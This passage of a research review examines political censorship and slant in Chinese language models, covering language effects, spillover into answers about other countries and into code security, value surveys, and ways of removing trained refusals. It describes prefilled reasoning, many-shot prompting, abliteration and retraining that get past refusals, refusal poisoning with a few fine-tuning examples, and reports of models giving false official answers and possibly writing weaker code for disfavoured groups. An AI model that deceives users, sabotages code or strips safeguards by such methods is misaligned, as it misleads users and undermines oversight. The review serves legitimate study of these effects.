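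Its scoring is also flawed because it failed any answer containing a phrase such as "province of China", which can occur in a sentence that reports or denies Beijing's claim. When Ko later applied keyword rules from the same family of benchmarks to Bolt's answers, 64 of the 89 that failed did not assert Beijing's position.

### How much of the shift do American models share?

Most of these tests concern a few subjects on which Beijing has a fixed position. Lim and Röttger (2026) tested a wider range of issues in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, drawing 30 about China and 30 about the United States from about 13,400 news articles. They inserted each issue into 100 realistic writing requests, such as for a letter or the plot of a novel, using three wordings of the issue and both languages, which made 36,000 prompts. Two American and two Chinese models answered every prompt. The researchers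 checked an AI judge against 500 human-labelled answers, then used it to classify each answer as supporting the issue, opposing it, neutral or a refusal.

The table below is based on their figures for the issues concerning China. Each number is the percentage of supporting answers minus the percentage of opposing ones, so a positive number means support was more common.

| Model | English | Chinese | Change | Refusals, English to Chinese |
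|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +35.6 | 1.4% to 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +17.2 | 1.5% to 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | +41.2 | 0.5% to 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | +42.5 | 1.7% to 5.3% |

Every model became more favourable in Chinese, by an average of about 42 points for the Chinese models and 26 for the American ones. The Chinese models' shift therefore can't be attributed entirely to the mandate, since well over half of it also appears in models the mandate does not cover. The remaining 15 points or so are a rough estimate of what is particular to the Chinese models. The sample is small, with only two models from each country, and GPT-4o-mini's change is closer to DeepSeek's than to Llama's.

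On issues concerning the United States, the American models became five to seven points more supportive in Chinese on the same measure, while the Chinese models became eight to ten points less supportive. Some of the American models' favourable answers about China may therefore reflect a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. The Chinese models' change was more selective. However, a supportive answer does not always favour the country concerned, since the issues listed for the United States include a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and those listed for China include cyber-espionage.

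Language had a somewhat larger effect than country of origin across all 60 issues. Lim and Röttger measured both with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances, and got averages of 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin. Pan and Xu found that language made much less difference than origin, but they were counting refusals. The last column of the table suggests that both findings can be right, because in Chinese, refusals rose by more than three points for the two Chinese models and hardly changed for the American ones, while the slant of the answers changed in all four.

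### Three explanations

One possible cause is that developers write their political training examples mostly in Chinese and English. The trained behaviour would then be strongest in those languages, as it is in R1. This would also explain why refusals on issues concerning China increased noticeably only in the Chinese models. Bolt shows that trained behaviour can be limited to one language. When Ko asked Bolt and an edited copy in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence, they replied eight times out of 12 with a single sentence saying that NVIDIA's researchers had trained them. They never did so in English. The sentence names the company, so it probably comes from NVIDIA's post-training. But political training to satisfy Beijing can't explain why GPT-4o-mini becomes more favourable to China in Chinese.

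State-influenced text in pretraining data can explain why a model's answers change with language and script. Waight and colleagues showed that such text is common in Chinese web data and can slant a model's answers, and Ko found that it is more common in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese. In a sample of 740,000 documents from an open Chinese web collection, 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan used Beijing's political vocabulary, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. The difference remained among websites with the same domain ending, such as .cn or .com. However, most documents in both scripts used none of the political terms counted, and neither Bolt's nor Qwen's developer is known to have trained on this collection. The explanation fits the American models well, but it does not account for R1's behaviour in English and Farsi, where mainland text is a small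 part of the training data.

A model might also infer from the language who its reader is and write what that reader would expect. Ahmed and colleagues came close to testing this by asking questions in English and requesting answers in either Simplified or Traditional characters. Simplified answers were still less opinionated than Traditional ones in six of the seven models, although both Gemini models showed a similar difference on neutral nouns. The language of the question is therefore not the only cause. But a request for Simplified characters is also a clue to who the reader is, so the models could still have been adapting to the reader they inferred.

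Ko's four-sentence instruction to an edited Qwen model almost eliminated the difference between scripts. But the instruction stated both that the user was in Taiwan and that Taiwan was a sovereign state, so the model may have adapted to the user or simply repeated the claim.

Inferring a reader and absorbing slanted text partly overlap, because a model learns to predict text and the likely author and audience help it predict what comes next. In practice, they differ in whether stating the reader's identity can override the language. To test this, someone could ask in Simplified Chinese on behalf of a student in Taipei, and in English on behalf of one in Beijing, without telling the model anything about the disputed facts. If the answers followed the student's location, the model would be adapting to its audience, but if they followed the script, learned associations with the text itself would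 be the better explanation.

Researchers could isolate the effect of post-training by comparing R1 with V3 in every language, because the two share their pretraining. *R1dacted* ran V3 only on the English prompts. If slanted Chinese text in the pretraining data were the main cause, V3's answers should also move much closer to the official position in Chinese, and the gap between the models should stay about the same. If DeepSeek's post-training were the main cause, V3's answers should change little across languages, and the gap should be widest in the languages of the post-training examples.

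The available results are evidence that some models aren't following a rule specific to mainland readers. R1 gave official answers to most of its Farsi prompts, and Qwen3.8 refused to discuss 1989 in English, though few people in mainland China would write to a chatbot in either language. GLM-Z1 answered freely in English and guardedly in Chinese, so it could be following such a rule. It could equally have learned to be guarded only in the language of its training examples, and Frank's questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

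## Spread to other topics and tasks

Companies train the mandated disposition on examples about a limited set of subjects, and this training could affect the rest of a model's behaviour in several ways. It might change nothing beyond those subjects, so that a model guarded about Tiananmen writes freely about a massacre in another country. It might make the model insert statements about China where they are irrelevant, such as in an answer about Estonia. Or the model might learn a general outlook, for instance that no state should judge another's internal affairs, and apply it to Estonia, Chile and other countries that no training example mentioned. This last result would be much better evidence than the other two that the model had acquired a value.

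The effect can be very large on the trained subjects. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will assist information operations, which are organised attempts to influence public opinion. For comparison, it includes harmless claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests for the harmless claims and 18% for the critical ones. V4 Pro's compliance was 55 percentage points lower for the critical claims. Filters run by the models' providers may account for some of the gap. The comparison also can't show how far the behaviour extends, because the harmless claims differ from the critical ones in more than their connection with China.

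### Questions about other countries

In April 2026 CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and surveillance. Some were about the country's position on an international issue, such as the war in Ukraine. CEIAS asked the questions in English first, then in machine-translated Mandarin almost four weeks later.

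Anthropic's Claude scored each answer by how far China had displaced the country in the question. A score of 0 meant that any mention of China was relevant, and 1 meant that a few references were unnecessary. At 2, much of the answer was about China instead. At 3, the answer barely discussed the country in the question and resembled official rhetoric. The scale did not measure factual accuracy, so harsh criticism of the United States could score 0 if it did not use Beijing's framing.

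On politically sensitive topics in English, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia, then said that China, under the Party's leadership, promotes "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's slogans. CEIAS found the same pattern whatever the country's region, political system or relations with China. All four models gave ordinary answers to questions about food, geography, education and most economic subjects.

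The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 2 or 3. The last column covers all 40 questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Countries' policy on Taiwan, English | Questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% | 50% |
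| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% | 86% | 97.5% |

Across the four models, the average for the ten topics rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, but the models differed widely in how far the behaviour spread. Countries' policy on Taiwan is presumably one of the ten topics, since it had such a high rate. Without it, the English average is about 6% for Qwen and 4% for GLM, compared with 37% for Kimi and 30% for DeepSeek. Qwen's behaviour was mostly limited to Taiwan in both languages, while GLM's was limited in this way only in English.

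Qwen's position on Taiwan even spread to a question about food. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, then praised Taiwanese food as part of Chinese cuisine. The question did use the word "national", but a person who held Beijing's view could have recommended beef noodles without mentioning the island's status.

The answers about other countries look more like a habitual response than a general political outlook. In about two thirds of the 551 English answers that scored 2 or 3, the model barely discussed the country. A model committed to national sovereignty might instead say that Estonia's treatment of minorities is Estonia's own affair, or that foreign critics ignore local conditions. Some recurring phrases, such as "non-interference in internal affairs", could express a general principle, but CEIAS did not count how often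 the models applied them to the country in the question and how often to China. The answers that strayed from the country in question resemble Qwen3-8B's answers about other countries after Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened its Communist Party feature.

CEIAS suggests that keywords such as "human rights" and "sovereignty" trigger the diversions. It did not compare questions on the same subject with and without those words, so the models could equally be reacting to the subject. China's technical standards may encourage the diversions, since they limit refusals of harmless questions but not fluent digressions.

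The experiment has other limits. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and had an AI score the answers, without a blinded human panel. It reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own system prompts or run modified versions of the models. The models probably wrote the text about Australia and China themselves, since a filter would be more likely to block an answer than to write one, but a host's instructions could have prompted it. CEIAS also tested no American models for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in Mandarin is specific to models under the mandate.

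### Separate rules for China

China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) looked at how Alibaba's Qwen3 answers questions about China that are not especially sensitive. When asked about the country's international reputation, Qwen3 listed its achievements in renewable energy and poverty reduction and wrote that the world increasingly views China positively. It left out Pew Research Center surveys, in which views of China are broadly negative in many countries, although they have recently improved.

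The group then asked the question again, but wrote the start of Qwen3's reasoning themselves. In the inserted text, the model recalled its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and began a numbered list of things it must do in every answer. Qwen3 continued with instructions to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid negative or critical statements. When the group replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 wrote instructions to use neutral and objective language. It also wrote instructions to avoid political or sensitive topics for Kenya and Belgium, but not for the United States. On human rights, its instructions were again to use positive language for China, but to include both positives and negatives for the other countries.

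These lists are weak evidence of what Alibaba taught the model. The inserted words imply there are rules about China, and a language model will usually continue a numbered list whether or not it has any rules to recall. The comparison with other countries helps, because a general tendency to invent rules would not explain why only China's were positive. But an American model might also produce a more favourable list for China than for Belgium, and China Media Project did not test one. It says its method is still being tested.

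The difference between the lists matches Qwen3's initial answer, which was one-sided before anyone altered its reasoning. If the lists reflect its training, Qwen3 learned something broader than a set of banned topics but still specific to one country. A rule to speak well of China is a crude version of patriotism, one of the core socialist values. A more developed version would need to explain what makes China's achievements admirable, and that explanation would also apply to other countries.

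Training for foreign readers may be part of the explanation. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes an earlier test in which China Media Project asked Qwen in Chinese, Danish and English whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens its national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. The test used only one question, however, and CEIAS found almost no difference between English and Mandarin in a later Qwen model.

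### Computer code

A political disposition could also affect work with no political content. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested this in DeepSeek's R1. The American security firm wrote 50 programming tasks and varied only the system prompt, which told R1 whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 system prompts, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike used the published weights directly, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the results.

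R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any such detail, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. An AI judge rated the code. On 85 answers that a human had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

The Tibetan control system may be an extreme case. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because the company gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan settings. The sample sizes support this concern. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 for the baseline if it also had 250 answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. With 120 versions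 compared with the baseline, a few such gaps would be likely even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, led to significantly less secure code, but it does not publish the figures behind this broader claim.

Refusals showed a clearer effect. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then answered with a one-sentence refusal. Refusing to build a website for a banned group extends the mandated disposition from discussion to practical help, and a company might well have intended that extension.

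A later attempt to reproduce the results failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes the work, which gersonkroiz did with another participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They compared two of CrowdStrike's politically sensitive descriptions with a neutral one on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each, and saw no noticeable difference in how vulnerable the code was. They also saw none with simpler yes-or-no grading, or on 282 samples from a public security benchmark that used static analysis of the code instead of an AI judge.

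They also checked whether political details made R1 worse at programming in general. It solved the problems normally, even for a fictional company devoted to promoting Falun Gong. It refused only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This casts some doubt on the 45% refusal rate too, or at least suggests that it depends on the prompt's wording.

The failed replication is fairly weak evidence. The first experiment had 100 answers for each description, and a test of that size would miss a rise from 19% to 27% roughly 70% of the time. The grader also rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a political detail, which left little room for the rate to rise. The researchers lacked CrowdStrike's full methods and had no background in security. The benchmark with static analysis avoids some of these problems and is the best reason to doubt that the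 effect is large.

### Possible causes of the weaker code

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour across unrelated tasks. In the original demonstration, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20%, up from zero. Political training may similarly have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative traits, so that it behaved badly whenever those words appeared, but CrowdStrike, which proposed this, did not test it.

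R1's behaviour does not closely match the original effect. GPT-4o misbehaved on ordinary questions, but R1's code was about as secure as that of comparable models unless the prompt contained a sensitive word. Uren gives baseline rates of insecure code of 19% for R1 and 16% for a Western open model. Any misalignment in R1 would have to depend on the trigger, which would make it closer to a learned association than to a general change of character.

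Emergent misalignment is also less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Larger models were more susceptible, so R1, with 671 billion parameters, is a more plausible candidate than most. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples suppressed the effect, even when the examples came from a different domain. A company that trains a model on large amounts of working code might well remove the effect without trying.

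A loss of ability could also look like misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the usual way of measuring emergent misalignment does not separate the two. In the example CrowdStrike prints, R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution stored secret values insecurely, but it was also invalid PHP. Code that doesn't run is a poor way to sabotage a user, so this example may reflect a loss of ability instead.

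R1 may write weaker code for Tibet because training text that mentions Tibet includes few good programming examples. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* also raises thin training data as an explanation. The article reports earlier CrowdStrike figures in which the rate of insecure or faulty code rose from about 23% to over 42% for projects associated with the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of those requests. A model can be reluctant to help a terrorist group without any Chinese rule, so R1 may write worse code for any group it treats as disreputable. If so, political training would only have had to add Falun Gong and Uyghur organisations to that category.

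Different control prompts could help distinguish these explanations. If thin data were the cause, R1 should also write worse code for a control system in Bhutan, which rarely appears in programming text but is not taboo in China. DeepSeek-V3 should show a similar decline, because it shares R1's pretraining. If R1's political training were responsible, the decline should be larger in R1 than in V3 and appear for Tibet but not for Bhutan.

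### From narrow training to a general outlook

Experiments on other models show that the effects of political training can spread well beyond its subject. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers that took a right-wing position on economics. The answers were academic in tone, factually defensible and mild enough to pass content moderation. The model's answers then shifted ideologically on unrelated topics, sometimes to extremes. A company that trained a model on official answers about Taiwan could similarly change its answers about taxes or religion.

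In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation for such shifts. In four models, they identified some neurons that affected the model's stance on many political topics and others that affected only one. They reduced the spread from the trained topic to others by inhibiting neurons during fine-tuning. Similar training examples may therefore produce a general shift or one limited to the trained topic, depending on which parts of the network the training changes.

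Spread does not always produce a coherent position, though. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to favour teams from coastal America and another to favour southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but with no clear relation to the regions, and their explanations were sometimes incoherent or self-contradictory.

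The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow training to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. If political training works similarly, firms could use much the same examples and still get different results, as CEIAS found with Kimi and Qwen. Researchers therefore need to test Chinese companies' models to find out whether training has given them a general outlook.

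### Surveys of general values

The most direct measurement uses questions no censor would object to. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements on topics such as care, equality, loyalty and authority. The second was a set of 19 World Values Survey items on how far acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified. The researchers also had answers from people in each country, about 500 for the first questionnaire and more than 2,000 for the second.

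They adjusted for the tendency of some respondents to give high or low ratings throughout, then used cosine similarity to compare each model's pattern of answers with each person's. All 20 models resembled the American participants more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (about 0.29 versus 0.32). On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference.

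Prompting the models in Chinese, or telling them they were from China, reduced the gap only slightly. Much of the models' resemblance to Americans on the moral questionnaire came from items about care, which Americans and models rated highly and Chinese participants rated about average. On the World Values Survey, Americans and models found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

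These results are good evidence that training for the mandate did not give the models the moral attitudes typical of Chinese people. But the mandate in the Interim Measures concerns values that the Party has chosen, and a model could be loyal to the Party without disapproving of casual sex. Haslett and colleagues also left out the World Values Survey's questions about security and political regimes, because those items lacked answers from Chinese participants. Their 19 items therefore provide little evidence about the models' views on socialism, national unity or the Party's right to rule.

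The moral questionnaire also separates Chinese and American participants poorly, since the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. Still, every model leaned towards American answers much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, conclude the opposite, that models reflect the values of the country that made them. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from the debating site Kialo, then scored the answers on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. When each model answered in its home language, the differences between the American and Chinese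 models broadly matched those between people in the two countries on all six dimensions.

That comparison used only statements on which the American and Chinese models had disagreed, so it exaggerates the size of the difference. The selection does not determine the direction of the difference, so the match on six dimensions is still some evidence of a cultural effect. The pattern is much less clear in the full results. Individualism was scored from −2 to +2, with positive numbers more individualist. In their home languages, GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 and Llama 3 scored 0.35, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 both scored 0.13. All four were slightly individualist, and R1 scored 0.19 in English, higher than GPT-4.1. On acceptance of unequal power, R1 was closer to Llama than to Qwen.

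A model can also resemble Chinese culture without being socialist. The Chinese models tended to disagree that unpaid internships should be banned, which Negru and colleagues interpret as acceptance of hierarchy. The models also rejected a proposal that developed countries shorten the working year. Both answers fit Hofstede's description of China, but a socialist would more likely have taken the workers' side.

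Other research also supports the idea that models share values regardless of where companies build them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) mapped people and models together on ten basic values. Models of different origins clustered at the edge of the human range and were more uniform than any human population. Haslett and colleagues suggest that English-language training text and standard methods of making models harmless may both push models in this direction. Chinese companies use much of the same text and many of the same methods, and political examples are probably too small a part of their models' training to counteract this.

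Questionnaires may still miss an outlook that appears in a model's ordinary writing. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, warn that models answer direct questions inconsistently. They instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without mentioning that they were looking for moral judgments. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer seemed towards the person.

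Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese were harsher on Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The Interim Measures do not require sympathy with North Korean leaders, so this looks like the start of a wider political outlook. But it may not come from training for the mandate, because the comparison changed the language as well as the developer, and Chinese text may describe these leaders more favourably.

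Chinese models also differed among themselves. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than the others to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with centralised planning. Baidu's also leaned more towards China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one. Both companies are under the same mandate, so if either model has a general outlook, the company's own choices probably shaped it too. Averaged over all the languages tested, the Chinese models' assessments stood out for their harshness towards China's critics, which is close to what the law requires.

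## Resistance to prompts, retraining and weight edits

Anyone who downloads a model can try to change its political answers by changing the prompt, training the model further or editing its weights. Prompting is the mildest of these methods because it leaves the weights unchanged. A behaviour that a new prompt can remove is shallow in at least one sense, even if it would survive retraining or weight edits.

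### Prompts

DeepSeek's R1 will translate and summarise material on topics it usually won't discuss. In one *R1dacted* test, researchers gave it 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and English translations of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They saw no censorship in either task, although R1 suppressed its answers to more than 87% of direct questions on similar topics. A translator can disagree with a text and still translate it faithfully, so R1 might have a position on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and set it aside when translating or summarising. But the result makes it unlikely that sensitive words alone trigger the suppression.

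Getting R1 to answer direct questions required a prompt that started its missing reasoning for it. This recovered full answers to almost 98% of the 10,030 suppressed prompts. Of the 215 failures, 13 were plain refusals. In the other 202, R1 wrote out its reasoning but still declined to give a real answer.

About 97% of R1's suppressed responses were formulaic official statements. Nearly all of these disappeared along with the refusals, even though official answers don't depend on an opening apology. Both kinds of response began with the model skipping its reasoning, so both depended on the first few tokens. An official answer can evidently be as fragile as a refusal if the model commits to it at the very start.

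Casademunt and colleagues tried a wider range of prompts, on models that often gave false answers where R1 gave formulaic ones. Two methods worked best. One filled the earlier part of the conversation with unrelated questions and truthful answers, and the other presented the question as text to continue instead of a chat. The table gives the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one reference fact, and the percentage of refusals.

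| Model | False answers: normal | With examples | As plain text | Refusals: normal | With examples | As plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36.6 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.4 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.6 | 13.1 | 5.6 | 16.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.8 | 31.0 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 8.2 | 5.2 |

Neither method eliminated false answers in any model, but R1-0528's rate came close to that of GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that supplied the reference facts. GPT-4.1 mini itself contradicted a reference fact in 3.9% of its answers. The methods worked at least as well on the two much larger models as on the small ones, and a fifth model, MiniMax-M2.5, improved similarly. Greater size and ability apparently did not make the trained behaviour harder to get around.

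The truthfulness of the examples mattered less than one would expect. Filling the conversation with random chat also made the larger Qwen3 model noticeably more accurate, and the benefit of truthful examples peaked at 16 examples and then declined. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that models may lose some of their censorship training in longer conversations. R1-0528's reasoning often included remarks that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to make the model more likely to answer the sensitive one.

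Asking for honesty was much less effective. A system prompt that told the larger Qwen3 model never to lie or withhold facts lowered its false answers only from 36.6% to 35.2%. Telling the smaller model to be neutral, complete and accurate lowered its false answers from 45.4% to 36.2%, but raised its refusals from 17.6% to 35.4%. If the disposition were a considered position that the model weighs against honesty, one would expect an explicit appeal to honesty to do more than a change in the conversation's format.

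Reasoning was not a general remedy either. With reasoning turned on, the larger Qwen3 model's rate of false answers was still 36.6%. Starting the reasoning worked on R1 because of the particular way it had learned to suppress political questions.

### Why refusals give way more easily

In the table, refusals fell proportionally more than false answers in some tests but not others. With truthful examples in the conversation, R1-0528's false answers fell by about two thirds and its refusals by a little over half. Refusals fell more than false answers when Casademunt and colleagues supplied the start of the answer, which only restated the question. The smaller Qwen3 model's refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.0%, while its false answers went from 45.4% to 48.3%, a change within the margin of error. The larger model's refusals fell by about two thirds and its false answers by about a fifth.

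This makes sense if a refusal is mostly decided in its first few words, as Qi and colleagues found for harmful requests. A false answer isn't decided that early. An answer about 1989 that opens by restating the question can go on to give the official account as easily as a factual one, and each later claim can again follow either account.

A model can also prefer a false claim where refusing is not an option, so there is no refusal to remove. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026), which concerns small add-on networks for correcting such preferences, uses a test set of 31 facts on eight sensitive topics. For each fact, it compares the probability a model gives to a true statement with the probabilities of three false alternatives. An 8-billion-parameter model strongly favoured the true statement that the Chinese government used military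 force against civilian protesters in 1989. But it favoured a false alternative, by almost as wide a margin, over the true statement that discussion of the massacre is censored in mainland China. These are only two examples, and the second was worded more provocatively.

### Retraining

In the best-known attempt to remove the disposition by further training, Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts in several languages to produce R1-1776. *R1dacted* tested R1-1776 on its set of 10,030 prompts and found no refusals or formulaic answers. By that measure, retraining worked better than the paper's own prompting method, which had left 215 failures.

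The retrained model's answers were not more accurate, though. The researchers had two AI judges compare R1-1776's answers to 600 of the prompts with those of the original R1 after it had been prompted past its suppression. GPT-4.1 rated the original model's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy, but GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The original model correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s.

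The judges only compared pairs of answers, so these figures don't measure how often either model was wrong. Both judges came from the same company, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method. But the error about Qin shows that an answer can be free of official framing and still be false. Perplexity's training may have taught the model to write the kind of answer a critic of the Chinese government would give, including details it hadn't learned.

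The retraining was also less secure than it looked. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 in its original form and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The tests used an automated search that starts from one sensitive subject, checks whether the model refuses it, and uses each confirmed refusal to look for others. The compressed model refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed one answered. When asked about Tiananmen, it skipped its reasoning and refused in the same words as R1.

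A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had tested the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one to customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The clean result in *R1dacted* also came from Perplexity's service, so it presumably applies to the model after the fix.

Compression could have this effect if retraining changed most weights only slightly. For example, if retraining moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and compression then rounded every weight to the nearest 0.01, that weight would return to 0.50. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, Perplexity changed the weights just enough to change the model's answers, and small further changes could restore R1's trained refusals.

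Retraining on examples that don't mention China can also help. Casademunt and colleagues trained both Qwen3 models on up to 5,000 examples of general honesty, most successfully with examples in which an assistant says whether its previous answer was honest. The smaller model's refusals on Chinese politics fell from 17.6% to 0.9%, and the share of reference facts in an average answer rose from 14.1% to 52.3%. Its false answers fell much less, from 45.4% to 37.0%, and the larger model's fell from 36.6% to 32.9%.

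Part of the improvement may not come from training on honesty. Training on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions with answers from a Western model, also made the Qwen3 models more truthful. The same instructions with answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 produced no improvement. This counts against the idea that the models were simply drifting back towards their pretraining, as Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity predicts, because then any ordinary chat data should have worked. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have instilled non-Chinese values in the models. However, honesty examples written by the Qwen models themselves generally worked better than examples written by Claude, so Western text was not essential.

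Neither Perplexity nor Casademunt and colleagues tested how few examples would remove the behaviour, but very few are needed to install it. *R1dacted* describes adding ten examples about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 reasoning problems for an Alibaba model. The model then suppressed 82% of new questions about Taiwan when the ten examples were formulaic official answers, and 98.5% when they were identical refusals. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) similarly report in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* that a model will refuse a chosen topic most of the time if such refusals make up about 2% of its fine-tuning data. They argue that refusals are easier to induce than other new behaviour.

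The Alibaba model probably had some political training already, so the ten examples may have strengthened an existing tendency. Even so, the difference between 82% and 98.5% fits the rest of the evidence. A refusal is one short, fixed response that a model can learn or unlearn quickly. The official view of Taiwan involves many claims about history, law and public opinion, and ten examples cannot contain them all.

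### Abliteration

Abliteration removes a model's refusal direction, which editors usually find by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, without reference to politics. People who download an abliterated model often hope it will also be free of political censorship.

Casademunt and colleagues tested existing abliterated versions of both Qwen3 models. Refusals fell from 6.4% to 0.8% in the larger model and from 17.6% to 0.6% in the smaller. False answers fell from 36.6% to 23.4% in the larger model but rose from 45.4% to 57.8% in the smaller. If the smaller model's other answers stayed the same, nearly three quarters of the answers that replaced refusals contained a false claim.

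The improvement in the larger model may not be due to abliteration, because the people who edited these models also retrained them lightly to repair any damage, and ordinary chat training alone could raise accuracy. Casademunt and colleagues expect abliteration would remove most of the censorship on a set of questions the models always refused.

Ko compared every block of weights in the original and abliterated models, which gives a clearer view of what abliteration leaves in place. The edited version of NVIDIA's Bolt differed from the original in 100 of 843 blocks, and the edited Qwen3.8-Flash-Next differed in 144 of 1,223. The editors had reported changing all of these blocks.

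The original Qwen refused 26 of 243 open questions, including 23 of the 27 about 1989. Its four answers about 1989 followed the official account, and none mentioned soldiers firing on civilians. The edited Qwen refused none of the questions. The table shows its scores on paired statements, from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's or, for 1989, the documented record. The last column gives the edited model's scores after Ko added a four-sentence system prompt.

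| Topic and script | Original Qwen | After abliteration | With system prompt as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Traditional | −0.07 | +0.20 | +0.97 |
| Taiwan, Simplified | −0.36 | −0.15 | +0.95 |
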